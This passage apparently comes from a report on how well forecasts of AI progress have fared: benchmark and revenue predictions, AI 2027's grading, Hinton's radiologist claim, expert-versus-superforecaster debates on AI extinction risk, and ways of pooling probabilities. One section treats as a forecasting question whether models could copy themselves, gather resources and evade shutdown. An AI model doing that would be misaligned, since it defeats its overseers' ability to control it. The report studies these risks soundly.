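A good forecaster should see some unlikely things happen, but if these four questions were unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1-in-32,000 chance of getting all four results, and the specialists' forecasts about a 1-in-500 chance. The questions are related, because better language models raised all the scores, so it is fairer to say that both groups missed one big development, the superforecasters by more.

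The specialists may have forecast AI progress more accurately because they understood AI better, or just because they were more optimistic about their own field. The climate questions suggest that optimism was at least part of the reason. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

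Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of the tournament forecasters, partly because they were looking only about a year ahead.

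| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
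| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks. The best score on the benchmark was 2% when the survey opened. OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 24%, and the organisers updated the survey's reference figures a few weeks after its launch.

Respondents underestimated revenue more than anything else in the survey. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, and many expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of only $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents had unusually high expectations of AI's abilities, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it, and they overestimated how much the public would worry.

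Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. Someone can expect high scores and still think AGI is far away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. Epoch AI gives this as a key difference between Lifland and Erdil, whose timelines were then far apart. But the survey covered only a narrow range of opinion, with 90% of respondents expecting HLMI by 2040, so it can't show how well someone like Brooks would have done.

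### Benjamin Todd's review

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He then joined the LEAP panel. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
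|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

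Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were too low, but most of the panel's were even lower, so the typical expert and superforecaster missed by more. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it nearly did in 2026. Even a new time-horizon forecast could quickly go out of date. The record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened LEAP's spring 2026 survey, and METR's result for Mythos Preview doubled it before the survey closed.

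Todd thinks he made two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also treated low scores as if they would rise by a fixed number of points. A score that doubles every four months goes from 2% to 32% in 16 months, while a score that gains two points every four months reaches only 10%.

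In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done pretty well by expecting what company leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to eighteen months. That is a generous allowance, since it permits up to three times the predicted wait, and a rule that works over six months may not work over five years.

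The misses also aren't independent evidence, because a forecaster who didn't expect the faster trend to last would be too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once. Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

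### A famous mathematics problem

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 ESPAI survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

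In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the next day.

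The researchers surveyed by ESPAI expected a wait of about 30 years, but it took less than two. If the chance is the same every year, a median 30 years away means about 2% a year, or a little over 4% by November 2026. The LEAP forecast works out at about 6% a year, or 9% by the end of 2026. Under all these forecasts, 2026 was unlikely but possible. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. When he did so in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

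Researchers also got the order wrong. In the 2023 edition of ESPAI, they expected HLMI in 2047, several years before they expected AI to solve the mathematics problem, but AI solved the problem first. They evidently thought such a problem was harder than doing everything that human workers do, which makes some sense, since human workers hadn't solved it. Someone who expects HLMI soon can argue that people who were this far off about mathematics are probably too late on HLMI as well. A sceptic can answer that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answer. The error is a good reason to distrust late dates for other work with checkable answers, but a much weaker one for work such as plumbing or running a school.

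### How *AI 2027* has scored

Most timelines contain few claims that anyone can check before AGI arrives. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains many because it describes an imagined future almost month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by early 2026. They calculated a pace for each measure. If something takes sixteen months instead of the eight in the scenario, its pace is 50%. They estimated the overall pace at about 65%, and in July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated it at 70 to 90%.

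The average hides large differences:

- The story had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the story gave the largest company $38 billion.
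- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.
- Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in the group's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph it published, because the graph contained an error.

The result also depends on how one combines the measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 65% in February. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, though they consider that a worse indicator. They chose the method and graded their own work, but they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result.

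If events moved at 65% of the story's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff shifts that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The story could therefore be too fast and still be wrong by only a year or two, which would make it far more accurate than a forecast of AGI in 2100. But the grading covers only the early part of the story, before AI takes over AI research, and most critics doubt the later part.

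How much AI speeds up AI research is the measure closest to that later part, and the hardest to score. Second Thoughts had pointed out that the group's own estimate of this speed-up was only 17% of what the story depicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the story. AI's contribution probably did grow quickly in between, but estimates that can change this much are a poor basis for declaring the story right or wrong.

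Kokotajlo also wrote an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviews it in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He was right that companies would make money from chatbots in 2023, that models would write notes to themselves before answering, and that AI assistants would take off in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by then, and by his account billions do. He was wrong that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps, and he expected new chip factories much too soon. He also thought developers would make agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead.

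This is a remarkable record for a five-year forecast, though some of it may be luck. Kokotajlo himself says he got lucky with the exact years. Readers are also more likely to hear about an old essay that came true than about one that didn't.

### Radiologists

The best-known forecast that was too early came from Geoffrey Hinton. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. In The New Republic's fuller quotation, he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that Hinton was on stage with Sutton and Bengio and that nobody objected. The argument seemed compelling at the time because reading scans looked like the kind of pattern recognition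 that neural networks had begun to do well.

The five and ten years Hinton gave for AI to replace radiologists have both passed. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton says he spoke too broadly, meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to read most medical images together.

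Gans separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice to stop training people. The job figures are mostly a test of the advice. Even if software had learned to read every scan better than a doctor, hospitals might still have needed as many radiologists. For example, if AI halves the time each scan takes and doctors then order twice as many scans, radiologists have the same amount of work. The advice was also the part that could do harm. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like this one.

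Hinton wrongly inferred from AI's ability at one skill that it could do a whole occupation. His case is therefore more relevant to forecasts about jobs than to forecasts of how models will perform on tests. Many short timelines that rely on benchmarks also lack support for this inference.

### Musk and Amodei

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. He didn't define "smarter", and AI could already beat any human at chess, but he was wrong on any ordinary reading of the word. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models at the end of 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, meaning it was expected to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people that long. Many people could do such tasks reliably.

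Todd's rule for company leaders would be too lenient on Musk. It allows a forecast up to three times as long as promised, so his 20-month forecast would have until April 2029. It might well come true by then, but anyone who had planned for it to happen in 2025 would have been badly misled.

Amodei's forecast about code was closer. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, AI was not writing 90% of code in general, and in November even Karpathy was still writing most of his by hand. But according to Infobae's report on an Anthropic securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. So the 90% forecast came true at Amodei's own company within 18 months, at the end of the range that Todd's rule allows.

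Whether Amodei's forecast was accurate depends on whose code he meant. An AI company that sells a coding model will use it earlier and more heavily than a bank with forty-year-old software, so an estimate of the share of code written by AI could be correct for Anthropic but much too high for the world. That share is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, since engineers at Anthropic still direct and review what Claude writes.

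### Scoring the date of AGI

The first big test of a short timeline will come by January 2028, when it should be fairly clear whether SAR arrived in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects if nobody deliberately slows down. The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, a question that comes due in 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists gave it 9%.

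Accuracy on short-range questions has so far helped little in deciding whose long-range forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The survey for 2025 found much the same for forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

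Even the arrival of AGI will give only limited evidence about whose forecasts were better. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 10% chance by 2030 and another gives it 30%. If it arrives in 2029, the second forecaster did better, but the first was not refuted, because events with a 10% chance do happen. AGI will arrive only once, and it would take dozens of similar questions to tell which forecaster's probabilities were more accurate.

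Forecasts of a very long wait are even harder to score. Brooks's guess of 2200 for human-level AI could be proved wrong next year, but probably nobody alive today will see it proved right. He has partly solved this by also making nearer-term predictions, such as that no robot will seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. If one appears in 2032, readers will know long before 2200 that he was too pessimistic about machines. Ng gave no nearer dates with his forecast of "many decades", so nobody may be able to judge it until the 2050s or later unless AGI arrives first.

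## Whether discussion narrows the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people with opposing views about AI to argue with each other, once for four months and once for eight weeks, and very few changed their minds. Both experiments were mainly about the risk that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, not about when AGI will arrive. But participants also gave some forecasts about timing, which help explain why they disagreed about the risk.

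### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to a post that the institute wrote with Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts included AI researchers, biologists and people who study threats to humanity in general. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's reasoning. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the institute designed these four stages to reward both accuracy and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the institute also tried bonuses for predicting what other participants would say.

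The median AI expert's final forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, and that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views".

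The discussion may have been too limited to persuade anyone. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback and described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before.

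### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained that forecast well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this second group.

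The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, both people had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

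The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. This small convergence wasn't all due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. One sceptic doubled an estimate simply because most other people's were higher.

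Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. After eight weeks of discussion, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written for itself. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

Scholars in other fields often don't change their minds in adversarial collaborations either. In a survey for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The organisers of the AI project also picked people because they disagreed strongly, so its result is little evidence of whether argument would move someone who had never thought about AI risk.

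### What a question is worth

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers suggested about 250 ideas, and the organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts and a few for longer study. For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes and their estimate of the risk if it was. Their estimate if the answer was no follows by arithmetic.

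A question helps to settle a dispute if two people can expect to be closer together once they know the answer. Here is an invented example:

| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 40% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

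Ann and Ben disagree about how likely a yes is, so this calculation uses 25%, the midpoint of their estimates. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 29.5 + 0.75 × 9.5, or 14.5 points, so answering the question should close about a quarter of the current 19-point gap. On this simple measure, the answer helps only because Ann and Ben give different chances of a yes. If they gave the same chance, the expected gap would stay at 19 points however far each would move, provided Ann remained the more worried of the two, because each person's current estimate is already an average over the two answers.

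Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. Their best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. They calculated its value for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the middle pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. A yes would widen this gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried while the sceptic would barely change their estimate. A no would narrow it to about 19 points. Both thought no was more likely, so they could expect to end up about one point closer, roughly 5% of the gap.

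The answers to several popular questions, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, would have given the median member of either group no useful information about the risk. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030 and the concerned group gave it 10%, but the median sceptic's estimate of the risk didn't depend on whether it did. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but by the participants' own account such a success should have done little to reduce their disagreement.

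These values depend on people knowing what would change their minds, and they may not. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI. Their answers could also change with more thought. On a question about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first, concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent about an hour.

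A dispute about the speed of AI progress may be easier to settle. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the institute, in which eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups also estimated the chance if tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

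That result applies only if the answer is yes, and the groups could remain as far apart as before if it is no. The result also didn't extend to the effects of faster progress. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, was more than 18%, while the superforecasters' was less than 0.5%. Even assuming that AI progress had become ten times as fast did not close that gap.

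### Dates in a dispute about risk

In the 2023 project, both the sceptics and the concerned group thought "powerful AI" would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' low estimate of the risk must therefore come mostly from what they expect to happen after such AI arrives. The two groups may still have had different timelines, because someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both give a 90% chance by 2100.

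The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

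The two groups' views of the danger were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for most people.

| When it happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

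(These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The dispute about risk by 2100 was therefore partly about timing. The disagreement about timing was more about how long AI would take to become dangerous than about when it would match people at mental work. One sceptic said his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

### Nine months of news

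LEAP tracked how people updated their views by repeatedly asking about AI's impact on society by 2040. Over nine months, the experts' average answer rose by 0.20 points on Silver's scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while the public's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, rose by only 0.07. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

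One point on this scale is a large difference, equal to the gap between electricity and agriculture, so the 74% includes people who changed their minds noticeably. In the first survey, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", like credit cards, as the likeliest level. Nine months later, they most often chose "technology of the century". Still, about one person in nine gave a much lower answer the second time, despite rapid progress in between. Some of the large changes in both directions may just be people answering a hard question inconsistently.

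The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, which is more convergence than either debate produced. The comparison is loose because people can raise their estimate of AI's impact without expecting extinction. The panel has given dates for AGI only once, so nobody can yet check whether those are converging too.

### Why people stay apart

The simplest explanation is that people start from different assumptions. Robert Aumann, a game theorist, proved that ideally rational people can't disagree if they start with identical beliefs and if their rationality and the probabilities they each give are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice.

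Two people can reason perfectly from the same evidence and still end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 25%. Both then see a test result that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, so each should multiply their odds by five. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%, and the worried person's rise from 1:3 to 5:3, or about 63%. They agree completely about the evidence, but the gap between them, in percentage points, has more than doubled. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the result would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and eight weeks of conversation rarely supplies evidence that strong.

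The starting points differed partly because the two groups used different reference cases. Sceptics thought of new technologies, which usually change the world slowly, while concerned participants thought of humans, whose arrival drove many less intelligent animals extinct. The choice of reference case also affects which outcome seems to need explaining. If five independent things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%, but if five such things must all go right for humanity to survive, the risk is about 97%. Evidence about a reference case can still change someone's mind. One participant cut an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected. Timelines depend on similar choices, since Brooks reasons from the slow spread of self-driving cars and the AI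 Futures Project from the rapid growth of time horizons.

People also trust different sources. For each side, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic found this question uninformative, and in the middle pair the answer was expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%. This needn't be tribal loyalty. If someone whose judgment you respect changes their mind, they have probably learned something important. You learn much less if you already think the person's reasoning is faulty. But the groups did come from different circles. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with only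 9% of its superforecasters.

Forecasters get too little feedback to correct their errors easily. Most research on forecasting skill covers events up to two years away, and nobody has been scored on forecasts for 2100. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions, so the answers couldn't show which group was right about extinction. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI reached gold-medal level in 2025. A superforecaster could respond by expecting AGI sooner without changing their estimate of extinction risk.

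Lack of feedback probably explains disagreement about timelines better than disagreement about risk. In METR's pilot, people expected one test result to remove most of their disagreement about the speed of AI progress, but no amount of acceleration they considered would settle their disagreement about its effects on the world. Different starting assumptions seem to matter more for disagreement about risk, and the 2023 participants could describe each other's assumptions accurately without adopting them.

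## How to combine forecasts that disagree

Most forecasters change their estimates little after weeks of argument, so anyone who wants one probability from several people has to combine their answers. Forecasters call this aggregation. The result depends on the formula and on how much weight each person's answer gets.

### Three formulas

Suppose three people give AGI a 1%, a 20% and an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. Three formulas are common:

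- The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people, (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3.
- The median is the middle answer when the answers stand in order.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 (1 to 4). For three people, the combined odds G are the cube root of o₁ × o₂ × o₃, and the combined probability is G / (1 + G).

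Here the odds are about 0.0101, 0.25 and 4. Their product is 0.0101, and the cube root of that is 0.216, which gives a probability of 0.216 / 1.216, or about 18%. The last column shows the results if the most sceptical person says 0.01% instead of 1%.

| Formula | 1%, 20% and 80% | 0.01%, 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17.8% | 4.4% |

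Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 20%, 80% and 1%, and the third then lowers 1% to 0.01%. The mean of the probabilities hardly changes, because 1% and 0.01% are less than a percentage point apart. Their odds differ by a factor of about a hundred, so the forecast from the geometric mean of odds falls to about a quarter of its old value. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this method as an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 0.1% to 0.01%, and 0% is infinitely far away. If the third researcher said 0%, the combined forecast would therefore be 0% too.

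### Which formula fits

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on how the forecasts are related. The mean is correct if exactly one forecaster's model of the world is right and you don't know whose. If the three people above each have a different model of AI progress, and each model has a one-in-three chance of being right, the chance of AGI by 2035 is about 34%. The sceptic's exact figure should then barely matter, because nearly all of that 34% comes from the possibility that the sceptic is wrong.

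The geometric mean of odds is correct when the forecasters repeat the same evidence, so that asking another one adds no information. If each has separate evidence, neither formula moves the combined forecast far enough from their starting probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% and then independently find evidence that lowers their forecasts to 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the event, which together makes 9 to 1, so the combined forecast is 10%, lower than either expert's. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined forecast would be 50%.

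This third method multiplies the strength of everyone's evidence, so it requires knowing what probability each forecaster assigned before seeing that evidence. It gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2035 if the three AGI forecasters began at 50%, but a 45% chance if they began at 10%. The method is nearly useless here because nobody knows what a reasonable starting probability for AGI is.

Forecasting tournaments often use a milder correction called extremizing, which moves the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites research showing that averaged probabilities tend to be too cautious, although simple averages often do as well as more complicated methods. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), averages are too cautious because they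 don't fully combine the different information that forecasters have. The case for extremizing is weaker for AGI, because many forecasters rely on the same few charts and there are no earlier AGI questions from which to estimate how large the correction should be. Extremizing would also lower a combined forecast of 34%, which would have been a mistake on many recent questions about AI.

The forum post recommends the mean as a quick rule, partly because the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters consider whether AGI will arrive before 2035, between 2035 and 2060, or later if at all. Each gives 50% to a different one of these outcomes and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, for a total of only 97%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* defines the formula for several outcomes so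 that the total is 100%. In reply to a similar suggestion, the post's writer pointed out that the answer for one outcome would then depend on whether anyone asked about the others.

The stronger objection is that one unreliable person can move the geometric mean of odds without limit, but can't move the mean of a large group very far because probabilities can't go below zero. Commenters on the post gave one example that favors the geometric mean and one that favors the mean. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people calculate from the sequence's length that this is almost impossible, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19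 virus. The tenth person is right in this case, even though the numbers could be the same as in the lottery example.

One commenter also reported that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median and the average of log odds consistently beat the mean. That is good evidence for questions with early deadlines, where forecasters have learned when an extreme answer is safe, but nobody has had that practice with AGI. To give AGI by 2035 a chance of 0.01%, a forecaster must be almost certain that no unexpected method will work and that their own reasoning contains no serious mistake. Forecasters gave low probabilities to several results in mathematics that AI then achieved, so extreme answers about AGI deserve less trust than extreme answers about lotteries. This favours the mean or the median over the average of log odds.

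### Averaging dates

When forecasts are dates, one extreme answer can distort the mean. Suppose three people's median years for AGI are 2028, 2045 and 2400. The mean is about 2158, more than a century later than two of the three expect. If the last person says 2700 instead, the mean moves to 2258, but the median of the three forecasts is still 2045. The median can also handle an answer of "never" by counting it as later than any date, while a mean requires a number for every answer.

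An analyst combining whole probability curves can average the probabilities that forecasters give for each year, or average the years in which their curves reach each probability. Suppose one person is sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, another is sure of 2090 to 2100, and each spreads their probability evenly across those ten years. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance to each decade. Averaging the years gives a 100% chance that AGI arrives between 2060 and 2070, which both people consider impossible.

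*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods always produce the same average date (2065 in this example) but that averaging quantiles, which here means averaging years, always gives a narrower spread. It argues that the narrower curve can still be the better forecast. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested quantile averaging on data from 49 studies of expert judgment and, in 28 of them, rejected the hypothesis that it was statistically accurate at the 5% level. For AGI, where experts disagree by decades, averaging years would make the group look far more certain than its members are.

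### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski had to make these choices when he reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI data. AI Impacts had averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year and reported forecasts of 2047 for AI that can do every task (HLMI) and 2116 for AI that can do every occupation (FAOL). He combined the answers to both questions, giving them equal weight, and took the median.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
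|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the older method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

His 50% date falls between the other two, but his 80% date is earlier than both because he used the median. In the early years, most respondents give a probability near zero, but a minority give high ones that raise the mean. In the late years, most are nearly certain, but a minority still give low probabilities that reduce the mean. The median isn't affected by how far those minorities are from everyone else, so its curve starts lower and then rises faster. His 20% and 80% dates are therefore 55 years apart, compared with 79 years for the older curve for tasks, even though the respondents hadn't become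 any more certain.

Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and he calls the mean a reasonable choice. He picked the median because it gives the same curve whether he applies it to probabilities or to years. A few enormous answers made the mean of the years unusable. The geometric mean of odds also failed, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and one such answer can determine the result for the whole group.

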